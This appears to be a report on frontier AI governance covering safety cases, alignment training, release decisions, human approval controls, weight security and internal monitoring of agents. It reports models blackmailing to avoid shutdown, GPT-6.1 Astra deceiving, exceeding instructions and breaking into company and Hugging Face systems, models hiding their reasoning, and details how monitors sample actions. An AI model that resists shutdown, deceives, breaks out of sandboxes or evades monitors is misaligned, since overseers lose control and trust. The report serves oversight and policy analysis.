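4. **Collect evidence for each part.** For the 2.5%, the company hires skilled people to act as criminals and attack the complete service, with as much time as real criminals would take. The formula 3/*n* from the last section gives the number needed: 120 independent attempts, all unsuccessful, put the 95% upper bound at 2.5%. The number of attacks comes from police and insurance records.
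5. **Calculate what remains.** The result is 100 × 0.04 × 0.025 = 0.1 extra successes a year, half the limit.
6. **Look for ways the argument could fail.** The worst is a jailbreak that every criminal learns about. The share who get help would jump from 2.5% to 100%, adding 3.9 successes a year, or 0.075 a week. The unused half of the year's allowance would be gone in about nine days. The company therefore also needs evidence that it can find and close a jailbreak within days.
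7. **State when the case expires.** If attacks double to 200 a year, the margin disappears. A new model version, or new tools that make the old one more capable, would also require a fresh look.

Laying out the argument this way lets a reviewer see its weak points. The 120 attempts are probably too few, because testers who share techniques are not independent. The assumption of 100 attacks is weak because, as noted earlier, easier attacks attract more attackers. A reviewer might also object that the claim covers only hospitals, when the same model could help criminals attack banks or water companies.

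There are good reasons to be wary of safety cases, but they are mostly reasons to have someone independent review the case. The people who write safety cases usually want the model released, and a developer can adjust uncertain numbers until the total falls below the limit. The arithmetic can also make a guess look like a measurement. But a developer that writes no safety case still relies on the same guesses, and nobody can see them. The 0.2 remains the company's own choice, however, and no calculation can show that the hospitals' patients should accept it.

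### How far alignment training carries over

A safety case about misuse can rest largely on filters and account checks. If the danger is that the model itself will misbehave, for example by sabotaging its assigned work, the developer depends more on alignment training, which aims to make the model act as its developer intends and has to work even in situations that nobody tested.

In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included no examples of models using tools as agents.

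Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, and in which the assistant always behaved well, reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethical obligations, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits covering a wider range of situations, so a regulator who saw only the 1% figure might wrongly consider the problem solved. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

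Less similar material worked better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. The model matched the best test result with one twenty-eighth of the data and also did best on the wider audit. In another experiment, they used documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were specifically about blackmail.

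These results come mostly from Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report other encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a new benchmark, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the study provides little evidence about failures that nobody yet knows how to measure.

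Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which show that some training carries over well. Lindsey's warning matters more for a safety case, because the developer has to show that its own training carries over to the situations where its model will operate, not just that good training sometimes does.

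A description of a model's training is weak evidence that its safeguards suffice. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The two models could end up with different values, even though a regulator that inspected only the fine-tuning would have seen no difference between them.

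Developers can use monitoring to catch what training fails to prevent, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. This matters for OpenAI, whose researchers call monitorability "a core pillar of our safety cases" in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low et al., 2026). A safety case that depends on monitoring should therefore include a test of the monitors for each new model, and should expire if the monitors start to miss too much.

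### What a rule can mandate

A legislature can reasonably mandate a safeguard if competent developers know how to build it and an inspector can check that it works. For models that developers run on their own servers, this covers filters against specific dangers, identity checks before customers get the most dangerous abilities, and records of what agents do. A rule could also require that agents have no internet access until a named person grants it. All of these measures would have been familiar to the leading companies in 2026, but SB 53 requires a company to use them only if it has promised to.

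A company can comply with such a list by installing a poor filter. Requiring a minimum score on a public test would not solve this, because developers could train on cases like those in the test, with the results that Kutasov and colleagues describe. A better rule would require outside testers to attack the complete service with requests the developer has never seen, and to replace those requests regularly. It could also require the developer to report how many harmful requests pass every layer, and to close known jailbreaks within a fixed time. The Code partly does this by requiring robustness under attack, but signatories set their own numerical limits.

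Nobody can yet build a model that behaves well in every situation or refuses every disguised harmful request. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot guarantee their systems will always behave as intended. A law that required such a guarantee would prohibit every frontier model if regulators enforced it literally. More likely, regulators and companies would settle on a weaker reading, leaving the public with less of a guarantee than the law appeared to give.

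For alignment training, a rule can only require a serious attempt and honest evidence about the result. Developers can keep some tests out of training, disclose whether they trained on similar cases, and explain how much of their safety case depends on the training working. The Code already requires signatories to describe the limitations of their safeguards. One example it gives is that training on bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify, which is very close to what Kutasov and colleagues found.

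A rule can be firmer about what a developer must do when its evidence of safety is weak. If a developer cannot show that its agent will use internet access responsibly, the rule can require the developer to withhold that access or limit the agent to a few supervised customers. Such restrictions make the product less useful and will sometimes prove unnecessary. But an inspector can check that they are in place, whereas trusting the agent with access means relying on predictions about the model's behaviour that neither the inspector nor the developer can make with much confidence.

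## Assigning responsibility, release decisions and human approval

A good safety case makes no difference if nobody has the job of questioning it or the power to stop a release. California's SB 53 requires large developers only to describe the internal governance meant to ensure that staff follow their framework. The EU Code goes further by specifying which responsibilities a company must assign.

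### The Code's four responsibilities

Commitment 8 of the Code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to define four responsibilities for systemic risk. It also describes one way to assign them that the Code presumes is sufficient.

| Responsibility | The job | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or an independent council |
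| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | The executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check their work and carry out risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

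Although the head of product usually wants the model released, it can make sense to give that person ownership because they control the schedule and the budget, while a separate safety team can often only advise. FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, reached a similar view after discussions with practitioners who manage risks such as misconduct and system failures. In its view, ownership works best with the decision-makers closest to the source of the risk, provided that experts outside the business line challenge them. Problems may persist or recur where firms spread responsibility across teams and nobody is accountable from end to end.

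The Code's scheme closely follows the "three lines" model that banks and other large companies use. The first line takes and manages risks, the second supports and challenges the first, and the third is internal audit. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) stresses that internal audit is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Without it, directors learn about the company's risks mainly from the executives they are supposed to supervise. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) found that most big technology companies had internal auditors, but that these auditors often neglected AI's risks to society. It advised research laboratories to set up an internal audit function.

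The Code allows other arrangements, because signatories may divide the responsibilities "as suitable" for their structure. A company might use that phrase to give ownership and monitoring to the same executive. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) addresses how to interpret the commitment. It considers the wording, the surrounding law and the purpose of each measure, along with the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has a practical effect). It concentrates on the division of responsibilities, which it identifies as most in need of clarification, and gives companies a detailed checklist. A reading based on purpose would count against merging the two roles, since an executive who monitors their own decisions adds little oversight.

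*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the published frameworks of twelve developers in late 2025. Scores for risk governance were low, with a median of 20% and a range from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. None of the developers had a central function coordinating all its AI risk management, and eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Only G42, an Emirati company, had set up a formal risk committee.

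The Code also requires boards to oversee whether the people in these posts have adequate staff, money, information and computing power. A risk officer without enough computing power to rerun a test has to rely on the research team's account of the result. Signatories must also promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's suggested indicators include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who take information about systemic risks to the authorities.

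### From evidence to a release decision

Suppose a developer has a new model that is very good at finding software flaws, and the head of product wants to sell it. Under the Code, the decision would go roughly as follows.

The head of product, as owner, submits the test results, the safety case, a list of the safeguards' known weaknesses, and a proposal for who will get access. Who gets access matters because a model too dangerous for anonymous users may be acceptable for vetted ones.

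The risk officer then challenges the evidence, asking whether the testers had enough time and whether anyone attacked the complete service or only the filters. Many of the answers depend on choices missing from a table of scores. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that deciding what counts as a conclusive evaluation, or when to stop testing, shapes a model's safety profile, yet nobody compels developers to disclose these choices as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating how companies should choose. The Code already requires some of this disclosure, because a signatory must tell the AI Office how it ran its evaluations and how it decided to proceed, but a company could do both without mentioning that its testers had wanted another month.

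The signatory then decides whether to sign off on the release, which can go ahead if the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory must withhold the model, restrict access to it or, if it is already on the market, withdraw it as necessary. The signatory must then improve the safeguards and assess the risk again. It must also tell the AI Office whether outside evaluators or governments influenced the decision.

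At OpenAI, leadership accepts or rejects the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch until safety concerns are resolved. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* announced that the committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. The committee can use its power to delay a launch only if it hears about a problem, and the company's leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations for major releases. Internal audit is meant to guard against this reliance on leadership for information.

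An approval should also come with conditions. As the Code requires, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may fail. For the model that finds software flaws, one condition might be that only verified security teams get full access, and another that the company suspends new accounts if a jailbreak remains unfixed for more than three days. Each condition needs someone assigned to check it, or the company may discover only after an accident that it was not met.

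Finally, a signatory must review the decision as circumstances change. It must update its report to the AI Office if one of the conditions fails, a serious incident occurs, or new tools materially change what the model can do. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months. If its own changes to the model undermine the original justification, it must finish a full new assessment before customers get the changed version.

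### Two models that companies held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company gave up a product it had expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

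OpenAI set the "bar" itself, as neither SB 53 nor the Code sets a permitted level of deception. Both could still have applied indirectly, because OpenAI's official framework rules out deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and California requires the company to follow that framework. But in the explanation, Jain did not say that the model posed a catastrophic risk, and a model can be too dishonest to sell without posing one. Company policy probably had more influence. Some weeks earlier, eWeek quoted Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, as saying that OpenAI had put in place "requirements and expectations for safe development". If those requirements covered deception, the company was keeping to a standard it had set before it knew how this model would behave, which is harder than inventing a standard as a launch date approaches.

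In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public over concerns about misuse, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

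Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it cannot have required this restriction. The company's compliance framework might have required it, and the Code lists restricted access among the measures for a model whose risk is unacceptable. However, the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until August. Anthropic therefore had a good deal of freedom in April, and the restriction seems to have depended mostly on its own judgement.

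The two companies chose different remedies because the dangers were different. Vetting customers helps prevent misuse, but it does much less to protect against a model that deceives its users, because vetted customers such as a hospital's security team can be deceived too.

These cases show that companies sometimes hold back a valuable model even when no law clearly requires it. They can't show how often companies release a model they should have held back, because decisions to overrule the risk officer rarely become public. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised the White House to adopt "robust internal controls" and accept independent audits, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. As the title suggests, the promise adds no legal duty.

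### Rules for organisations that use the models

A developer's decision to release a model cannot determine how a bank or a hospital should use it. Organisations that deploy AI have two widely used voluntary guides.

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides risk management into four functions. Under *govern*, organisations assign roles and set policy; under *map*, they describe the system and the people it may affect; under *measure*, they test it; and under *manage*, they decide what to do about the risks, including whether to deploy the system. The framework calls for organisations to define and document their processes for human oversight but does not prescribe a particular approval step.

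ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Unlike the NIST framework, it allows an outside body to certify that an organisation meets its requirements. The certificate shows that the organisation has a process for assessing its AI agents, but not that any particular agent is safe.

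The EU AI Act's binding rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission, these include tools that sort job applications, score exams or decide who gets a loan. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

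Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier postponed them (text reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as surgical robots. An employer that uses AI to reject applicants therefore has more than a year before the act requires it to put a competent person in charge of the system.

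Even then, many AI agents will fall outside these rules. An agent that writes software or orders office supplies is not usually a high-risk system, although it can do expensive damage. In guidance from April 2026, the European Commission described its thinking on agents as preliminary. It noted that a model's autonomy and tool use can help determine whether the model poses systemic risk, but this affects the duties of the model's developer, not those of the company using the agent.

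### Turning "a human must approve" into software

An approval rule should not depend on the agent choosing to ask, because some agents, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, do not check back for instructions. Koch's purchasing agent, for example, needs human approval for any order above 5,000 euros. This rule needs three mechanisms.

The first is an approval step. When the agent tries to place an order for 8,000 euros, the software holds the order and sends a named manager the supplier, the amount and the reason. If the manager doesn't answer, the order expires. The approval must apply to that exact order, or the agent could get approval for one purchase and then change the supplier.

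The company also has to limit the agent's permissions. The agent's payment account should reject anything above 5,000 euros unless the approval system has released it, and the agent must have no way to change the limit or approve its own request. The company also needs a limit on the daily total, because the agent could otherwise place ten orders of 4,900 euros and spend 49,000 euros without anyone's approval.

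The last mechanism is a log that the agent cannot edit. JPMorgan Chase considers the ability to trace what agents do foundational to other preventive controls. Depending on the use, the records the bank suggests identify the person, software or other agent that started, set up, approved or oversaw the agent. A record that "a user" approved the order is less informative, because that user could be another agent.

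Software can enforce some rules about approval completely and others only in part.

| Rule | What software can enforce | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Orders above 5,000 euros need approval | Block the payment until approval arrives | Judging whether the order makes sense |
| Nobody may approve their own request | Compare the two identities | Noticing that two colleagues approve everything for each other |
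| The agent may not use the internet without permission | Close the connection by default | Deciding when to open it |
| Approvers must be competent | Check that they have completed the training | Finding out whether they learned anything |
| A model may be released only if its risk is acceptable | Keep the model off the public service until the named people sign | Deciding whether the risk is acceptable |

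The software can guarantee that somebody approved the order, but not that the person thought about it.

### Whether approvers catch mistakes

People who check a computer's work tend to trust it too much, a habit known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

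Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded from the research on human oversight that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. Green also warns that requiring oversight can make a faulty system look legitimate. The AI Act requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Awareness probably won't be enough, since trained specialists did badly on the kind of images they assess for a living.

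Managers who approve an agent's requests may do worse than the radiologists, because harmful requests are rare among many harmless ones. Suppose an agent sends a manager 200 requests a day, and one in a thousand is harmful. The manager sees one harmful request every five days. At 30 seconds per request, the work takes 100 minutes a day and leaves little time to investigate anything. If the company used permission limits for the routine cases and sent on only the ten most consequential requests, the manager could spend ten minutes on each in the same total time.

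Requiring more approvals can make oversight worse. A company can test its approvers the way a developer tests its monitors, by planting harmful requests and counting how many the approvers stop.

### Safety roles in teams of agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, which makes it less clear who is responsible for the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, for five of Anthropic's Claude models. A standard team had one project manager and eight programmers, each with a separate part of the task.

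In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose which requirement to meet.

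Teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave on another.

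Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Then they estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the standard team remained after accounting for these three behaviours.

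| Arrangement in the sepsis task | Extra cases caught, compared with the standard team | Extra cases after accounting for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The safety document was a set of specifications that the project manager wrote before dividing up the work. The lead's advantage mostly disappears once the three behaviours are taken into account, which suggests that having a lead helped by getting someone to test the program and fix it. The document seems instead to have made the agents more cautious in general. Using both was most reliable across the two programming tasks, though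 it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on news recommendations.

Several more obvious measures did not reliably help, including having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety. The second result fits FMSB's observation about human teams, since a duty that everyone shares is easy to leave to someone else.

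The evidence that a safety lead helps is stronger than the evidence for why it helps. The researchers varied the team's structure themselves and ran most combinations about 30 times, but their explanation depends on correlations and on another model's reading of the transcripts. The explanation was also much weaker in the news task, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models came from one company, and both programming tasks were small.

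A company copying the arrangement has to decide how much power to give the lead. In the experiments, the lead could edit every file in the shared workspace, which conflicts with the usual advice to give each agent only the permissions its task needs. A lead that misbehaves can damage the whole workspace. Giving it only a veto would reduce this risk, but the reviewers in the experiments already had a veto over each programmer's work and did not reliably close the gap.

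## Securing model weights and governing internal use

A model can be dangerous even if its developer does not release it. Someone can steal its weights from the developer's computers, and the developer's staff may use it long before any customer can.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why the weights are the part most worth protecting. They are the product of all the developer's spending on data, computing power and research. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights avoids the cost of training, and the developer cannot take the copy back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irretrievably.

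A model can also cause a security breach itself. In August 2026, Anthropic named two dangers besides ordinary theft: its own models might hack their way out of its systems, and attackers might use AI models to break in. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that during testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own internal systems and those of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Unlike a customer's agent, an agent working inside a developer may be able to reach source code, training data and other models.

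### What the Code and SB 53 require

Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers a model and the physical infrastructure around it from development until the signatory deletes or publishes the weights. The signatory must name the attackers its defences should stop, including outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any others it should expect given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. A company whose model could help a foreign intelligence service would find it hard to justify leaving such services off its list, even though the Code does not mention them.

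A model is exempt if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption covers more models as open-weight models improve.

An appendix to the Code lists default measures. A signatory can replace one with an alternative that achieves the same aim, but must give the AI Office a justification. The table lists some of these measures beside controls that Anthropic described in its February 2026 Risk Report and its August statement.

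| Aim | Default measure in the Code | Anthropic's description of its own controls |
|---|---|---|
| Keep outsiders off the network | Multi-factor login, limits on shared accounts | Physical security keys; only approved company devices can log in |
| Know where every copy is | A register of all devices and locations that store weights, with alerts for copying to unmanaged devices | Blocks on writing weights to storage outside the secure area |
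| Make stolen files useless | Encryption in storage and transit; decryption only into temporary memory | Not among the ten controls it lists |
| Slow down theft | Limits on the rate of output | Limits on data leaving sensitive environments |
| Guard against insiders | Background checks, training, few people with direct access | A second employee approves access; privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour |
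| Contain the models | Virtual machines and isolated code execution | Isolated environments for training and tests; computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default |

The Code classifies a model that copies out its own weights or sabotages training as an insider threat. This is sensible because such a model, like a dishonest employee, starts with legitimate access. But background checks and training courses don't work on models, so the developer has to rely on isolation and monitoring.

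California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own defences. However, AGORA's text of the act defines catastrophic risk to include risk from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a developer cannot ignore a risk merely because it has not released the model.

### Security levels and what developers claim

RAND's five security levels give companies and governments a common scale. Each level describes the attackers that a developer's defences can probably stop.

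| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies or similar organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. RAND interviewed 32 experts and roughly averaged their estimates of which attackers could carry out each one. The security levels are therefore informed judgements, and a year without a theft would not prove that a company has reached SL5, the highest level. A separate *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has started to turn that level into requirements for data centres.

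The Code suggests RAND's report as one source of guidance against which signatories can compare their measures, but it doesn't require a particular security level. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker noted that no company states its level publicly, and guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

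Anthropic describes the attackers its security standards are meant to stop instead of giving a RAND level. In February it said that its stronger standard protects against most criminals, activists and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore seems to fall short of a full SL3, which covers insiders.

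Anthropic wrote that defending against well-resourced attackers would need more investment than it had yet made. By August it considered its Mythos models capable enough to attract such attackers. It had spent the spring cutting the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights, and had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Outsiders cannot tell from the published account which attackers the improved defences would stop.

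In a study of security rules for the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors, RAND identifies four elements of a regime that companies comply with: a capable institution, security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. California has an enforcer for weight security but leaves the requirements to the companies, and its SB 53 sets up no routine inspections.

### Limits on outgoing data

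Limits on outgoing data work because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would have 800 gigabytes of weights if each parameter took up two bytes.

| Maximum outgoing rate | Time to copy 800 gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 11 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 18 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 74 days |

At the fastest rate, the theft finishes before a security team can meet, while at the slowest the team has more than two months to notice it.

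The limit still has to let the model's answers through. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so staff who generate a billion tokens a day need only four gigabytes of outgoing data a day. A thief who used all of that allowance would need 200 days to remove the weights. A public service that produces a trillion tokens a day needs a limit a thousand times higher, and a thief could then remove the same weights in about five hours. Outgoing limits can therefore protect an unreleased model much better than a popular one, if the developer keeps the two on separate systems.

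A thief can shorten these times by compressing the weights, with some loss of quality, or avoid the network by carrying a disk out of the building. The Code therefore also calls for restricted entry to data centres and regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices.

None of this protects the methods used to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that research ideas are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass one on in a short conversation. SB 53's security provision covers only the weights. A competitor or foreign government that learns a better training method still has to pay for computing power, but needs less of it.

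### Monitoring agents inside the company

Anthropic's February report describes in unusual detail how the company monitors its own agents. Employees can review commands before its coding agent, Claude Code, runs them, but most employees approve code changes and simple commands automatically. Anthropic considers the remaining human review weak because harmful commands are so rare, a problem that approvers face in any company.

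Anthropic adds an AI supervisor. For more than 90% of employees, it examined at least a tenth of the agent's code edits and commands, and each time it also read the other actions in that session. If it picks actions at random, a harmful action at the very end of a session has a 10% chance of review. One followed by 20 more actions has a much better chance:

1 − 0.9^21 ≈ 0.89, or 89%

The supervisor flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Other models removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

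In tests, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated subtle attacks and did better on three smaller sets. But older and weaker Claude models helped generate some of these tests, so the results may overstate how well the supervisor would catch a newer model that was trying to hide. The supervisor also caught attacks only after they had happened, which is acceptable for sabotaged code, since staff can repair it, but not for stolen weights.

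A failure elsewhere in Anthropic's operations showed how long misbehaviour can go unnoticed when monitoring is limited. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the company discovered the three break-ins mentioned earlier only when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion prompted it to review old transcripts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic would notice the next time. The comparison is slightly unfair because the break-ins began in an outside firm's test environment, but Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

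Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors its high-risk tests in real time. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed, and to have the model look for ways out under close supervision. It has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal work by its most capable agents.

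### When outsiders learn about a model

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, meaning when it makes the model available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A company could therefore have thousands of employees and far more AI agents using a model every day without having to publish a report on it. The act does not specify whether another company in the same corporate group is a third party.

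California's Office of Emergency Services receives more information than the public does. Large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The act does not specify what a summary must contain. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need to see them, and the state's public records law does not cover them.

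The summaries are likely to stay within the office. From January 2027 the office must report each year on safety incidents, in anonymised form, but the act does not require it to report on the summaries. The act also expressly allows state officials to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries.

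The table follows an invented model that a developer first uses internally.

| Stage | California SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The published framework applies | Lighter tests at set points; development continues only if the risk is acceptable |
| Extensive internal use | Review of risks and safeguards, as the framework describes; confidential summary of any assessment | Use continues only if the risk is acceptable |
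| Release | Public transparency report, on the day of release at the latest | Full report to the AI Office, normally by the day of release |
| No release | No public report on the model | No report on the model falls due |

The Code imposes stricter duties before release, but its main report is also due only when the signatory places the model on the market. The AI Office can ask for records of the signatory's important decisions, but this helps only if it already knows there is something to ask about.

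A regulator who reads carefully could learn of a stronger internal model from the report on a released one. In that report, a signatory must outline how it plans to develop the released model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how its more advanced models may differ from its current ones. SB 53's transparency report covers only the risks of the model being deployed, even if an unreleased model generated much of the deployed model's training data.

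Companies have good reasons to keep some of this confidential. A detailed account of how agents could get round a company's controls would help anyone planning to exploit the weaknesses, and news of a breakthrough might push competitors to hurry. These reasons justify withholding details, but they don't justify hiding from the public that a company relies on a model more capable than any it sells.

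### Models that stay in-house

The public knows about one such model, Model 2, because Anthropic disclosed it in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August under the company's voluntary policy. Staff used the model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to sell.

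Model 2's lead depended on the measure. Mowshowitz notes that it led by only 1.5 points on a general index of capability, or about a month of progress. On a test of whether a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. An advantage in research matters more inside a developer than outside it, because the model can help build its successors. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements.

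By November the gap between internal and public models had apparently grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Staff disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

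Mills cites anonymous sources and gives no test results that an outsider could check. The claim about capability still has strong support, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Publishing that proof did not make the model available to anyone, so it would not have triggered a transparency report under SB 53. The claim that the models are hard to control has less public evidence, though the summer's break-ins make it believable.

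Neither company denied the account in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Six days later, Anthropic announced that it would delay its latest frontier model by six weeks to work on protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

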